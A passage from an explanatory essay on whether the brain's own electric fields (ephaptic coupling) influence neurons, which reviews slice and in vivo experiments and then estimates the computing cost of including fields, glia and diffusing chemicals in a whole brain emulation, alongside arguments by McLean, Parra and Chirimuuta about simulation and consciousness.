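Here I_n is the current leaving the membrane at site n (negative where current enters the cell), r_n is the distance from that site to the chosen point, and σ is the conductivity of the tissue, treated as the same everywhere and in all directions. For a current of 1 nanoampere, a distance of 50 micrometres and a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, φ is 10⁻⁹ / (4π × 0.3 × 50 × 10⁻⁶), or about 5 microvolts. A resting neuron needs a change of roughly 10 to 25 millivolts to fire, which is thousands of times larger.

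A real neuron produces less than this because its inward and outward currents sum to zero. Suppose 1 nanoampere leaves the cell at one point and enters at another, 100 micrometres further from the electrode. At 50 micrometres from the nearer point, the inward current reduces the potential from 5.3 to 3.5 microvolts. At 500 micrometres the two currents almost cancel, leaving 0.09 microvolts, a sixth of what the outward current alone would produce. Far from such a pair, called a dipole, the potential is inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

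*Sometimes extracellular recordings fail for good reasons* (2026) shows that the cancellation is complete in a cell whose membrane behaves identically everywhere, so the cell produces no potential outside itself, however strongly it fires. A neuron has an external field only because its channels and inputs are unevenly spread.

Neurons produce a stronger combined field when they fire in synchrony. If 10,000 neurons contribute equally and in step, their total is 10,000 times the contribution of one. If their timing is random, most contributions cancel and the total is typically only about 100 times the contribution of one. Alignment also strengthens the field. The pyramidal cells of the cortex stand side by side with their long dendrites (input branches) parallel, so their dipoles point the same way and add up.

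The field affects another neuron because the voltage across a membrane is the potential inside minus the potential outside. Raising the outside potential at one part of a cell lowers the membrane voltage there and makes firing less likely, while lowering it has the opposite effect. If the outside potential changes equally all around the cell, the inside potential changes by the same amount and the membrane voltage stays the same, so the field affects the cell only if the outside potential differs from one part of the cell to another. As Fröhlich and Schmidt (2013) explain in *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS)*, this makes large pyramidal cells much more sensitive to fields than compact inhibitory cells.

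### Metal and mica in the visual cortex

The first well-known tests of whether fields matter were tests of a theory of perception. Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, proposed that currents spread through the visual cortex as through any continuous conductor, and that their overall pattern has the same structure as the shape a person sees. If he was right, a piece of metal in the visual cortex should short-circuit the currents and distort vision.

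*A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) describes how Karl Lashley and two colleagues put gold foil strips and gold pins in the visual cortex of monkeys in 1951 to short-circuit the electric currents there. They found no disruption of the animals' vision and concluded that electric currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration". In 1955, Roger Sperry and his colleagues ran a harsher version of the experiment with cats. They put tantalum wires into the visual cortex of some cats, and in others they put plates of mica, an insulator, to block the currents rather than short-circuit them. The cats could still tell a triangle from similar figures nearly as well as before.

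Hunt and MacIver, who favour field theories of consciousness, blame Lashley's study for decades of neglect. They cite a later rebuttal by MacIver, who argued that the relevant fields permeate the whole tissue, so disrupting them at the surface would leave most of them intact. The formula gives this some support. A metal strip evens out the potential along its surface and bends the field nearby, but has little effect at distances much greater than its length. Metal in salty fluid also conducts slow currents poorly, because charge builds up where the two meet. Current can flow around a mica plate.

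These criticisms weaken the tests, but Köhler's theory remains doubtful. If the exact pattern of current across the cortex determines the shape an animal sees, dozens of obstacles should distort that shape at least a little. The tests are even weaker evidence against modern ephaptic coupling, in which a field shifts a spike by a few milliseconds, because Lashley and Sperry measured whether animals chose correctly. An animal might do so even if many of its spikes came slightly early or late.

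### Changing the field in slices of brain

Later experimenters were able to apply fields of known strength and watch individual cells. Field strengths below are in volts per metre (V/m); 1 V/m equals 1 millivolt per millimetre.

Hunt and MacIver credit Anastassiou and colleagues (2011) with crucial evidence that natural fields can coordinate spikes. In slices of rat cortex, the team blocked the synapses with drugs so that cells could not influence one another in the usual way. They used up to 12 fine glass pipettes to stimulate the tissue and record from inside and just outside the cells. One pipette, 50 to 150 micrometres from a cell body, passed a weak alternating current, which created fields averaging 0.7 to 5.9 V/m.

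In silent cells, a field of about 3 V/m changed the membrane voltage by only 0.16 millivolts. The team then injected a steady current into 25 cells to make them fire two to four times a second. The field hardly changed the number of spikes, but it made them cluster at a particular phase of its cycle. A field of 0.7 V/m was enough to do this at one cycle per second, but at 30 cycles per second it took about 5.6 V/m. When the team recorded from four neighbouring cells at once, the slow field drew their spikes towards the same phase, even though no synapses were working.

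Such a small voltage can matter because a cell on its way to firing is already close to its threshold. If its voltage takes 100 milliseconds to climb the last 10 millivolts, an extra half millivolt makes it fire 5 milliseconds earlier. However, the experiment was a favourable case because the cells received steady input. In a living brain, thousands of synaptic inputs make the voltage fluctuate by far more than the field does.

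Fröhlich and McCormick's *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity* (2010) reports experiments on active networks in slices of ferret visual cortex. These slices alternate spontaneously between bursts of activity (Up states) and silence (Down states), much as the cortex does in deep sleep. According to the review *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, steady fields of 0.5 to 4 V/m sped up this cycle by shortening the Down states. Fröhlich and McCormick found that a weak effect on many connected cells at once could explain this, because the network amplifies it.

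They also applied an extra field based on the slice's own firing in real time. When this field encouraged firing during activity, imitating the effect they expected from the brain's own field, the Up states became more regular. When they reversed its direction, the gaps between Up states became more variable. In Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out*, Ole Paulsen, a neuroscientist outside the team, called this second result the important one. An added field might impose a rhythm on any tissue, but a rhythm that weakens when the added field opposes it suggests that the tissue's own field was helping. This isn't conclusive, because a field that discourages firing whenever the slice is active could disturb the rhythm even if the natural field did nothing.

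Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, avoided this difficulty by using fields the tissue generated itself. They cut slices of visual cortex completely in two and left the halves touching. They then used tiny puffs of glutamate, a chemical that excites neurons, to trigger Up states in one half at a chosen rate. In 10 of 16 slices, the other half's rhythm sped up or slowed down with the first, taking about 17 seconds on average to adjust. The two halves did not reach exactly the same rate.

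When the team put a thin sheet of Teflon between the halves, the electrical response still crossed, which rules out glutamate or potassium leaking across. Then they turned one half upside down. The field still reached it, but changing the rate on one side no longer affected the other. The dipole account predicts this, because a field that makes an upright pyramidal cell more likely to fire should make an inverted one less likely to. But the inversion result comes from only three slices. If each had the same 6 in 16 chance of showing no effect as the upright slices, all three would show no effect about 5% of the time.

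Dominique Durand's laboratory makes the stronger claim that natural fields can make neurons fire and so carry a wave through tissue. In *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically*, Chiang and colleagues (2019) found that slow waves in slices of mouse hippocampus travelled at about 0.1 metres per second, and kept this speed when the team blocked chemical synapses and gap junctions. Durand reports in *Neural WiFi* that waves also crossed a complete cut if the gap was no wider than 400 micrometres. Other scientists and reviewers reacted with disbelief and asked for more controls.

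In the most direct test, a circuit measured the field at one place and applied an opposing field to cancel it, and the wave stopped there. Applied fields of 1 to 5 V/m, about as strong as the slice's own, could also change the wave's speed. The wave travels much more slowly than the field because each group of neurons has to fire before its field can excite the next. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* (2022) reports that weaker waves, which don't make cells fire, crossed a cut at similar speeds in six slices.

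Anastassiou and colleagues found that fields of this strength did not trigger extra spikes, which seems to contradict Durand. The tissue may explain the difference, since Hunt and Jones, in *Fields or firings?*, include the hippocampus among the places where uninsulated neurons are packed together, which strengthens ephaptic effects. Durand's team also removed calcium from the fluid in some experiments to block synapses, and low calcium makes neurons easier to excite. The hippocampal waves are evidence that fields can carry activity under some conditions, but not that they usually do.

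### Single cells in the cerebellum

In the cerebellum, one cell's electric field can be enough to influence when its neighbour fires. Han, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Ephaptic Coupling Promotes Synchronous Firing of Cerebellar Purkinje Cells*, found that an unexpectedly large fraction of neighbouring Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's output neurons, fire within a millisecond of each other in awake mice. This synchrony required neither chemical nor electrical synapses. When a Purkinje cell fires, sodium rushes into its axon and makes the fluid outside more negative. This raises the membrane voltage of a neighbouring axon enough to open some of its sodium channels.

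The same team later studied the climbing fibre, an unusually powerful input to Purkinje cells. Chen's *Spooky Action Potentials at a Distance* reports that current from a single fibre's input changes the electric field up to 60 micrometres away and pauses about 18 neighbouring Purkinje cells for several milliseconds. Each fibre's parent neuron has about seven such branches, so one of its spikes could pause more than 100 cells. When the researchers reversed the direction of the current, the effect on the neighbours also reversed. Chen calls this a rare proof, since researchers often have to infer ephaptic effects by excluding other explanations.

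Basket cells inhibit Purkinje cells, and their axons form a sleeve around the start of the Purkinje cell's axon. This structure seems to help the field inhibit the cell, because a spike in the sleeve makes the fluid there more positive, which discourages firing. *Basket to Purkinje Cell Inhibitory Ephaptic Coupling Is Abolished* (2023) found that connections with a sleeve briefly reduced Purkinje firing by an average of 15%, even under a drug that blocks the chemical signal. This coupling is missing in episodic ataxia type 1, an inherited movement disorder. Its absence may contribute to the symptoms, but the mutation alters a potassium channel that many neurons use, so the disease does not isolate the effect of the field.

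*Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* (2025) models what happens when a spike dies out at the end of a basket cell's axon. It predicts strong, rapid inhibition of the Purkinje cell, which weaker excitation can follow about half a millisecond later. *Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum* (2026) examines recordings from pairs of cells during rapid eye movements. As the cells fired faster, spikes within 1 millisecond of each other became disproportionately common, while spikes 2 to 4 milliseconds apart stayed at or below chance. These cells have gap junctions as well as ephaptic coupling, so the recordings do not show how much of the pattern is due to electric fields.

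### Inferring a field's influence from recordings

It is harder to test whether fields organise thought across large parts of the brain. *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (Pinotsis and Miller, 2023) analyses recordings from monkeys doing a working-memory task, in which they saw a location, remembered it during a delay and then looked towards it. The paper uses machine learning and synergetics, a theory of how large-scale patterns govern the parts that produce them, to argue that electric fields guide neurons and link the brain areas that hold a memory.

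*Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* cites this alongside earlier work from the same laboratory, in which the neurons representing a remembered item changed from trial to trial while the electric field stayed more stable. McFadden takes this stability as support for identifying the conscious mind with the field. But a field that influenced nothing would also be more stable, because it is a weighted sum of the currents of many neurons, and their independent fluctuations partly cancel. For example, if 1,000 equal contributions vary independently, the relative variation of their total is only about 3% of the relative variation of each one.

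In an undisturbed brain, the field changes only when the currents that create it change, so the method also cannot rule out that a correlation between the field and later firing comes entirely from those currents and the synapses they accompany. A statistical model can show that the recordings are consistent with a field that guides neurons, but showing that the field does guide them requires changing it while leaving the synapses alone, as in the slice experiments. Hunt and MacIver describe the 2023 result as showing a causal role for fields in memory, which is more than this kind of analysis can establish.

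### How strong fields are in living brains

Natural fields vary greatly with the type of activity. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients* collects measurements from several studies of behaving animals:

| Activity | Field strength (V/m) |
|---|---|
| Theta rhythm (roughly 4 to 10 cycles per second) | 2–4 |
| Slow oscillations of deep sleep | 1.2 |
| Gamma rhythm (roughly 30 to 100 cycles per second) | 0.5 |
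| Ripples (very fast bursts in the hippocampus) | 1–2 |
| Sharp waves (large, brief events in the hippocampus) | 8–14 |

Slow oscillations are therefore strong enough to have influenced the timing of cells in the rat experiment. The natural gamma field is only about a tenth of what single cells needed at 30 cycles per second, so it would need help from the network or unusually sensitive cells to have an effect. Fields during seizures can reach 100 V/m, according to Caltech's *Neurobiologists Find that Weak Electrical Fields in the Brain Help Neurons Fire*. In their 2010 review, *Field effects in the CNS play functional roles*, Weiss and Faber regarded ephaptic effects as well established in epilepsy but less clear in the healthy brain.

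Experiments that apply a current through electrodes on the scalp have not settled whether the brain's natural electric fields influence its activity. *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms* (2017) used electrodes inside human patients' brains and found that weak stimulation did not pull sleep rhythms into step. But the measured fields reached only 0.16 V/m, several times weaker than those of the brain's own slow waves, so the result casts more doubt on this way of stimulating sleepers than on the influence of natural fields. The paper also notes that in behaving rats, fields of 1 V/m changed how much hippocampal neurons fired but not the rhythm of the tissue.

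There is therefore strong evidence that fields influence the timing of certain closely packed cells, and reasonably good evidence that they help to synchronise slow rhythms. None of these experiments cancelled the natural field in a behaving mammal and showed that the animal then acted differently. Durand mentions preliminary results in which activity crossed a complete cut in the hippocampus of living mice, which would show that the effect also occurs outside brain slices. An emulation that left out fields might make only small errors on many tasks, but nobody has measured those errors.

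### Substituting the field out of the equations

Including the field does not require a new kind of mathematics. Let x be the state of all the neurons, including the voltage across every patch of membrane, and let F be the field. The neurons change in a way that depends on both:

dx/dt = f(x, F)

The field has no independent history in the quasi-static approximation. Its value at each moment depends on the currents at that moment, and these depend on the neurons, so F is a function of x:

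F = G(x)

Substituting this into the first equation gives

dx/dt = f(x, G(x))

The field is no longer a separate variable, leaving only a rule for how neurons influence each other. The currents depend slightly on the field, so a simulator has to solve for both together. But once the membrane voltages are known, the equations have only one solution for the field.

For weak fields the result looks very much like a synapse. Let r_ij and r′_ij be the distances from current source j to the two ends of neuron i. The field adds this term to the equation for the neuron's voltage:

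a_i Σ_j k_ij I_j(x), where k_ij = (1/4πσ)(1/r_ij − 1/r′_ij)

The number a_i measures how strongly a potential difference between the cell's ends affects its voltage. The product a_i k_ij is a connection weight, like the synaptic weight w in the fly model, but it depends on the positions of the cells and the conductivity of the tissue, acts without delay, and is rarely exactly zero. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the term requires a lot of computation, but it is possible to compute.

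Several of the experiments changed one part of this term. Rebollo and colleagues cut the synaptic connections between two halves of a slice but left the ephaptic ones. They then inverted one half, which swapped the near and far ends of its cells and so changed the sign of k_ij. Chen and colleagues at Harvard reversed I_j. Fröhlich and McCormick made the total coupling stronger or weaker by applying a feedback field calculated from neural activity.

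The derivation rests on several assumptions, and relaxing most of them makes the equations longer without making them uncomputable:

- **Sources.** x has to include everything that produces current, so if glia contribute to the field, their state belongs in x as well.
- **Tissue.** Real tissue conducts better in some directions than others, which changes the weights k_ij. If its conductivity changes as cells swell or ions build up, x has to include that too.
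- **Speed.** If the field's travel time mattered, F would need its own equation, or the rule would need to refer to the neurons' recent past.
- **External fields.** An electrode on the scalp, for example, adds a field E(t) that the neurons do not determine. The equation becomes dx/dt = f(x, G(x) + E(t)), and the emulation needs E(t) as an input, just as it needs the light reaching the eyes.

A critic could reject F = G(x) by claiming that the brain's field has some power that standard electromagnetism does not give it. That would be a new physical hypothesis, which none of the experiments above requires. Substituting G(x) for F shows that a model can reproduce the field's effects on neurons without representing the field separately. It does not show that the field is unreal or does nothing, and it leaves open whether consciousness needs the field to be physically present.

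### Simulators that include the field

Most simulations leave out this feedback. Shifman and Lewis (2018) explain in *A generalized platform for modeling electric field effects on neuronal dynamics* that modellers usually simulate the neurons first and calculate the field afterwards, assuming the field is too weak to affect them. This method can predict what an electrode would record but cannot produce ephaptic coupling. Their platform feeds the field back to the neurons as the simulation runs. Hunt and MacIver list ELFENN, a platform that adds ephaptic coupling to models of spiking neurons.

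Models can include the field at very different levels of detail. *Ephaptic entrainment in hybrid neuronal model* (Cunha, Corso and colleagues, 2022) adds it to a quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron, a close relative of the leaky neuron in the fly model. Rebollo and colleagues represented each column of cortex by the average activity of its excitatory and inhibitory cells, and coupled two columns through electric dipoles, with no synapses between them. This model reproduced their experimental measurements.

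*Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (2026) describes a detailed model that divides the space inside and outside each cell into small elements and solves for the potential in all of them together with the membrane currents. In one test, two Purkinje cells with no synapse or gap junction between them began firing 5 milliseconds apart. The starts of their axons were 10, 5 or 1 micrometres apart, and the cells gradually synchronised if they were close enough. In *Sometimes extracellular recordings fail for good reasons*, two simulated Purkinje cells synchronised only when their sodium channels were clustered near the start of the axon, as in real cells. When the same channels were spread evenly, there was no external field.

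Adding ephaptic coupling to the fly model would take more than one extra term. The model's neurons are points, and the currents entering and leaving a point cancel exactly, so they would produce no field. A modeller would first have to assign each neuron a dipole or restore its shape from the microscope images, and then estimate where its channels lie. Taste neurons might be a good place to start, because they supply the model's input and a 2025 fruit fly study that McFadden cites found a membrane channel that tunes how sensitive they are to their neighbours' fields.

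## What added detail costs, and whether the need for detail ever ends

Modellers can write equations for glia, diffusing chemicals and electric fields, but a computer has to run them for a whole human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. Some critics also argue that modellers would never finish adding detail, because each new detail depends on others that the model would then need.

### The 2008 estimates

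*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, gives the best-known estimates of how much computing power added detail requires. It lists eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. For eight of them, it estimates the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time, based on the number of things to update, the operations per update and the updates per second.

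| Level | What the model tracks | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | Single neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | The above, plus about 100 small molecules per compartment | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | The above, plus protein concentrations | 10²⁶ |
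| Protein complexes | The above, plus how proteins are joined together | 10²⁷ |
| Location of complexes | The above, plus where they sit in the cell | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10⁴³ |

These are rough figures. For the spiking network, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second. These multiply to 10¹⁹, but the roadmap gives 10¹⁸. The comparisons below use the printed 10¹⁸, which makes any added detail look like a larger increase in computation than it would against 10¹⁹.

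In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that a level between the spiking network and the metabolome would be enough. Within that range, the most detailed level needs ten million times as much computing power as the least detailed. Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that a $1 million computer could run the spiking network by 2019 if supercomputer trends continued, or by 2042 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in the 2020s, but they typically cost about $600 million.

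### Computing power in 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the hardware requirements as radically uncertain, because nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. They estimate the hardware needed for two fairly simple models. One uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, like the fly model. The other divides each neuron into five compartments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. They conclude that emulating a human brain at either level would require a very large cluster, but one no larger than the biggest AI systems of the time. One of these, xAI's Colossus, had 100,000 chips that together could in theory perform over 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. Neither model includes glia, neuromodulators or the lasting synaptic changes behind new memories.

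Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that simulating one neuron and its synapses usually takes 1 to 10 million operations a second. Simulating 86 billion neurons would therefore take about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, close to the roadmap's figure for a spiking network.

These totals count only operations, so real simulations run more slowly than they suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Running on 14,012 graphics processors, it took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. In simulations of this size, moving data between chips often slows the work more than arithmetic does. The gap is widening because every two years peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold.

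### The arithmetic for each missing factor

The table below estimates roughly how much computing resources each factor would require in a real-time emulation of a human brain. The estimates assume 10¹¹ neurons, about as many astrocytes, and a brain volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres.

| Added factor | Calculation | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Astrocytes | 10¹¹ cells × 1,000 compartments × 100 operations × 10 updates | 10¹⁷ |
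| Ten diffusing chemicals | 1.2 × 10¹² cubes × 10 chemicals × 10 operations × 100 updates | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Neuron compartments | 10¹² compartments × 1,000 operations × 1,000 updates | 10¹⁸ |
| Electric field, pair by pair | 10²⁴ pairs × 1 operation × 1,000 updates | 10²⁷ |
| Electric field, faster method | 10¹² compartments × 1,000 operations × 1,000 updates | 10¹⁸ |

**Astrocytes** need little computation because their calcium changes over seconds. Ten updates a second should be enough, compared with 1,000 for a neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expected glia to increase an emulation's memory at least tenfold but its computing load much less. The number of astrocyte compartments is a guess. If every synapse needed its own, there would be 10¹⁵ of them and the computing load would rise to 10¹⁸, as much as the whole spiking network.

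The memory network of Kozachkov and colleagues would need far more computation at full capacity, with every branch of an astrocyte influencing every other. With 10,000 synapses per astrocyte, each cell would have 10⁸ pairs of branches, and the brain would have 10¹⁹. At two operations per pair and 10 updates a second, the network would need 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, 200 times as many as the spiking network, though real astrocytes may be much less densely connected.

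**Diffusing chemicals** are simulated on a grid of cubes 10 micrometres wide, and at each step some of the chemical moves between a cube and its six neighbours. This spacing is reasonable for dopamine, since the roadmap cites simulations in which a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away. Simulating ten chemicals would take about a hundredth as much computation as the spiking network, and simulating all of the 200 or so known neuromodulators would take about a quarter as much.

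The size of the cubes affects the amount of computation much more than the number of chemicals does. Shrinking the cubes from 10 micrometres wide to 1 would multiply their number by 1,000. Molecules would also cross each cube 100 times sooner, so the simplest numerical method would have to update each cube 100 times as often. Tracking ten chemicals would then take about 10²¹ operations a second, a thousand times the spiking network's total. Modellers could reduce this by using the smaller cubes only where they made a difference.

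The computation needed to simulate **electric fields** can depend heavily on the method. Point neurons produce no field, so each neuron here is modeled as ten compartments, which takes 10¹⁸ operations a second even before the field is included. Adding up every compartment's effect on every other, pair by pair, takes 10²⁷ operations a second, a billion times as many as the spiking network. A computer performing 10²⁰ operations a second would need almost four months to simulate one second of brain activity.

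The field can be calculated without summing over every pair of compartments. The fast multipole method treats nearby sources individually, but groups distant ones and replaces each group with a few numbers, such as its total current and its dipole. Another approach puts all the currents on a grid and solves for the potential everywhere at once. With either method, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of compartments, rather than with its square as in the pairwise sum. At 1,000 operations per compartment, the total is 10¹⁸, about the same as for the spiking network. The calculation would still put a heavy load on the links between chips, because distant parts of the model would have to exchange summaries of their currents every millisecond.

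Under the table's assumptions and with the faster field method, these additions together require about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would roughly triple the computation needed for the spiking network alone. A finer chemical grid or densely connected astrocytes could raise the total several hundredfold or more. The usual list of things spiking-network models omit therefore doesn't by itself show that the computation is impossible.

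### Unknown parameters

Zanichelli and colleagues consider missing data a more fundamental limit than computing power. Researchers rarely have both a wiring diagram and activity recordings from the same animal. Even when they do, many settings of a model can reproduce the same recordings, so experimenters also have to stimulate or silence cells and see what changes. Current sensors detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals in a living brain.

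The problem is worse in humans. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. At current speeds, scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and most such scans show little about which receptors and channels each cell has. The team proposes learning rules that predict function from structure in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then using those rules to fill in the missing values for larger brains.

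Neuropeptides take the least computation to add, but they may be among the hardest factors to measure. To add one, a modeller has to know which cells release it, how much they release, how quickly it disappears and what it does to each type of cell that detects it. Electric fields add far fewer unknowns, mainly the positions of the neurons' channels and the conductivity of the tissue.

### Whether each detail requires another

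In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean argues that a modeller who starts adding details will find it hard to stop. McLean argues against the practical version of computational functionalism, the claim that a simplified simulation of a human brain, running in real time on a computer that fits on Earth, would have the same conscious experience as that brain. The theoretical version is the claim only that a simulation of arbitrarily high fidelity would be conscious.

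McLean argues that the practical version is true only if some simplified description of the brain meets three conditions. It must be simple enough to run, contain everything that determines the experience, and be "causally closed", meaning that its present state predicts its future states without any lower-level information. A description in terms of spikes alone is simple but not closed, because glia and chemicals affect when neurons fire. Adding them makes the description more complex, and they have causes of their own that it would also need to include.

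McLean's main example is ATP, taken from the philosopher Rosa Cao's 2022 paper *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. ATP carries calcium waves between astrocytes. It also breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits neurons and makes animals sleepy. Inside neurons, ATP is a source of cyclic AMP, which changes how the neurons respond to other signals. McLean adds that ATP's movement depends on temperature, ion channels and electric fields, so a modeller who includes ATP may have to include those as well.

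McLean also thinks evolution makes a simple, closed description unlikely. Engineers separate software from hardware so that many machines can run the same program, but a brain never has to run another brain's program. Keeping the two separate takes energy, and natural selection tends to build new functions from what is already there. Like Thompson's evolved chip, this is a reason to expect many interactions between levels, but it doesn't show how precisely a model has to represent them.

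Cao's list includes the zebrafish's pathway from ATP to adenosine. The simple equations for that pathway gave the right direction for each result without tracking temperature or individual molecules. An accurate model would need more detail, but might not need everything that affects ATP. For example, something that changes ATP levels by a thousandth may make no difference to when the fish stops swimming.

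One reader of McLean's essay similarly objected that even a laptop isn't perfectly closed, since a wiring fault can change what it does, so McLean needs to specify how much error is acceptable. McLean agreed that closure is a matter of degree, but replied that with so many candidate mechanisms, at least one probably matters. Another reader answered that McLean would also have to show that the mechanisms that matter take a lot of computation to simulate. This seems right, given how widely the computing requirements in the table vary. Even if an approximate emulation didn't reproduce exactly the same experience, it might have a slightly different one, a question McLean left for a later essay.

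In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Parra (2025) makes a similar argument that relies more on speed. Parra argues that anyone who wants to ignore the complexity of real neurons should have to show that it is irrelevant, and compares brain models to fluid simulations, which work well without representing atoms but fail outside the conditions they were designed for, such as extreme temperatures. The warning is fair. For example, an emulation without the relevant receptors would respond wrongly to a new drug. But a healthy brain stays within a narrow range of temperature and chemistry, so an emulation doesn't have to work under all conditions.

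Parra also points out that electromagnetic fields act almost instantly, and argues that a computer reproducing their effects too slowly isn't functionally equivalent. A self-driving car that takes seconds to recognise a pedestrian is no substitute for one that takes milliseconds. If everything in a simulation slows down equally, the relative timing is still correct, but Parra replies that a detailed enough simulation would take longer than the age of the universe.

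The brain's electric field is a poor example of this problem, because its speed permits the quasi-static approximation, which makes the field easier to simulate. Parra's point about the age of the universe does hold at the roadmap's single-molecule level. At 10²⁰ operations a second, one simulated second would take 10²³ seconds, or more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. This matters only if an emulation needs detail close to that level.

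Mitchell Porter, who shares Parra's doubts about computational theories of consciousness, replied that hidden processes inside neurons don't challenge those theories and only mean that the simulation has to be a little more fine-grained. Parra objected that "a little more" could mean a great deal, and added that if consciousness is a particular substance, a simulation that leaves out its finer levels cannot be that substance. The first objection is about how demanding the added detail would be. The second is a physical-presence claim, so adding detail to the simulation would not resolve it.

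### What living material can do cheaply

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta further develops the argument about the resources that added detail requires in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*. Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do and can feasibly be run in a fundamentally different material. Existing neural network models can be run this way, but they leave out too much to account for everything the brain is known to do. A description that included the brain's molecular signals might account for all of it, but Chirimuuta expects that running it would take far too many resources.

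Brains evolved under tight energy limits, so Chirimuuta expects them to use the particular properties of their material in as many ways as possible. A human brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses around 2 megawatts. By analogy, a person signalling with an arm could use just two positions, up and down, or many different angles. Using many angles conveys much more information with the same arm, but that code depends on how arms move and is harder to transfer to, say, a lamp.

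Chirimuuta draws on Cao for the biological details. Chemical signals depend on the shapes of molecules and how tightly they bind, each neuron has a large set of chemical sensors, and many signalling reactions are closely related to the ones that keep a cell alive. Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly described the boundary between information processing and metabolism in the brain as "porous" in *Mind, matter, and metabolism* (2016). Chirimuuta also cites a related argument by Milinkovic and Aru (2026) about how biological and digital computation differ.

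Chirimuuta also argues, citing the 2024 book *The Brain Abstracted*, that neuroscientists make computational models by leaving things out. A model can therefore succeed, as the fly model did with feeding, without showing that the brain itself works in the same simplified way.

Whether only living material can perform a brain function depends partly on how one describes the function. A program cannot repair a real cell membrane or supply a real cell with energy. Chirimuuta sets such functions aside and considers only cognitive ones, but argues that the two kinds are hard to separate. Even when one reaction serves both kinds of function, an emulation doesn't have to perform both. If a neuron fires less when its ATP runs low, the emulation has to represent the falling ATP and the reduced firing, but it doesn't have to supply a living cell with energy.

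The energy argument gives good reason to expect that a digital copy of a brain would be much less efficient than the original. It does not show that the copy would need too much energy to run, because that depends on how much less efficient it would be. Chirimuuta accepts that biology tolerates some waste, and that cells have to suppress electrical cross-talk and unwanted reactions. A model can leave out the interactions that cells successfully suppress.

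Chirimuuta says that researchers still have to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate a circuit's chemical signals as well as its electrical ones. The table above gives a rough estimate for a whole brain, but it is based on the assumption that average concentrations in 10-micrometre cubes are detailed enough, which Cao and Chirimuuta might well dispute. If an emulation has to track 100 molecules inside every small compartment of every neuron, it would need 10²⁵ operations a second, according to the roadmap. A computer performing 10²⁰ operations a second would then take about 28 hours to simulate one second, and Chirimuuta would be right about present-day machines.

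### Where small details average out

Sandberg and Bostrom answer the worry about endless detail with scale separation. Processes at very different sizes or speeds can become independent enough that a model of the larger or slower ones works without including the smaller or faster ones. In a laser, for example, physicists can predict how the patterns of light grow and fade without following each atom. A computer's logic doesn't depend on the exact path of each electron. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so small eddies can change the large-scale flow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain has no suitable scale below which detail can be left out, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

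Parra also uses a laser as an example, but to argue that only an actual laser beam can reproduce everything a laser beam does. The two uses are compatible, because a model can predict a beam's behaviour without representing every atom, but it doesn't produce any light.

For diffusing chemicals, simple statistics suggest where the need for detail might end. The fluid between cells fills about a fifth of the brain's volume. If a chemical's concentration in this fluid is 100 nanomoles per litre, a cube of brain 10 micrometres wide contains about 12,000 of its molecules. Random movement typically changes this number by its square root, about 110 molecules, or 1%. A model at this scale can therefore replace the individual molecules with a concentration and lose very little. A cube 1 micrometre wide contains only about 12 molecules, and the typical variation is almost 30%, so a smooth concentration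 would be misleading.

Even in the smaller cube, a modeller might not need to know where each molecule is, because the model could add random variation of the right size. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, since its behaviour would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. Experimenters can estimate this noise by repeating a trial in the same animal and measuring how much the responses vary. In a comment on *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument (Andreas Mogensen)*, the user MichaelStJules applies similar reasoning to consciousness. Brains are noisy and differ a lot from one another, so exact duplication seems unnecessary unless errors build up into a state that no conscious brain would plausibly be in.

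An effect smaller than the noise can still matter if it always pushes in the same direction or affects many cells together. The weak fields that shifted spike timing in rat slices are an example, because random noise of the same size, added to each cell separately, would not make the spikes cluster. Sandberg and Bostrom also cite an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes affect behaviour. To leave something out safely, a modeller needs to know that its effects are small and that they average out.

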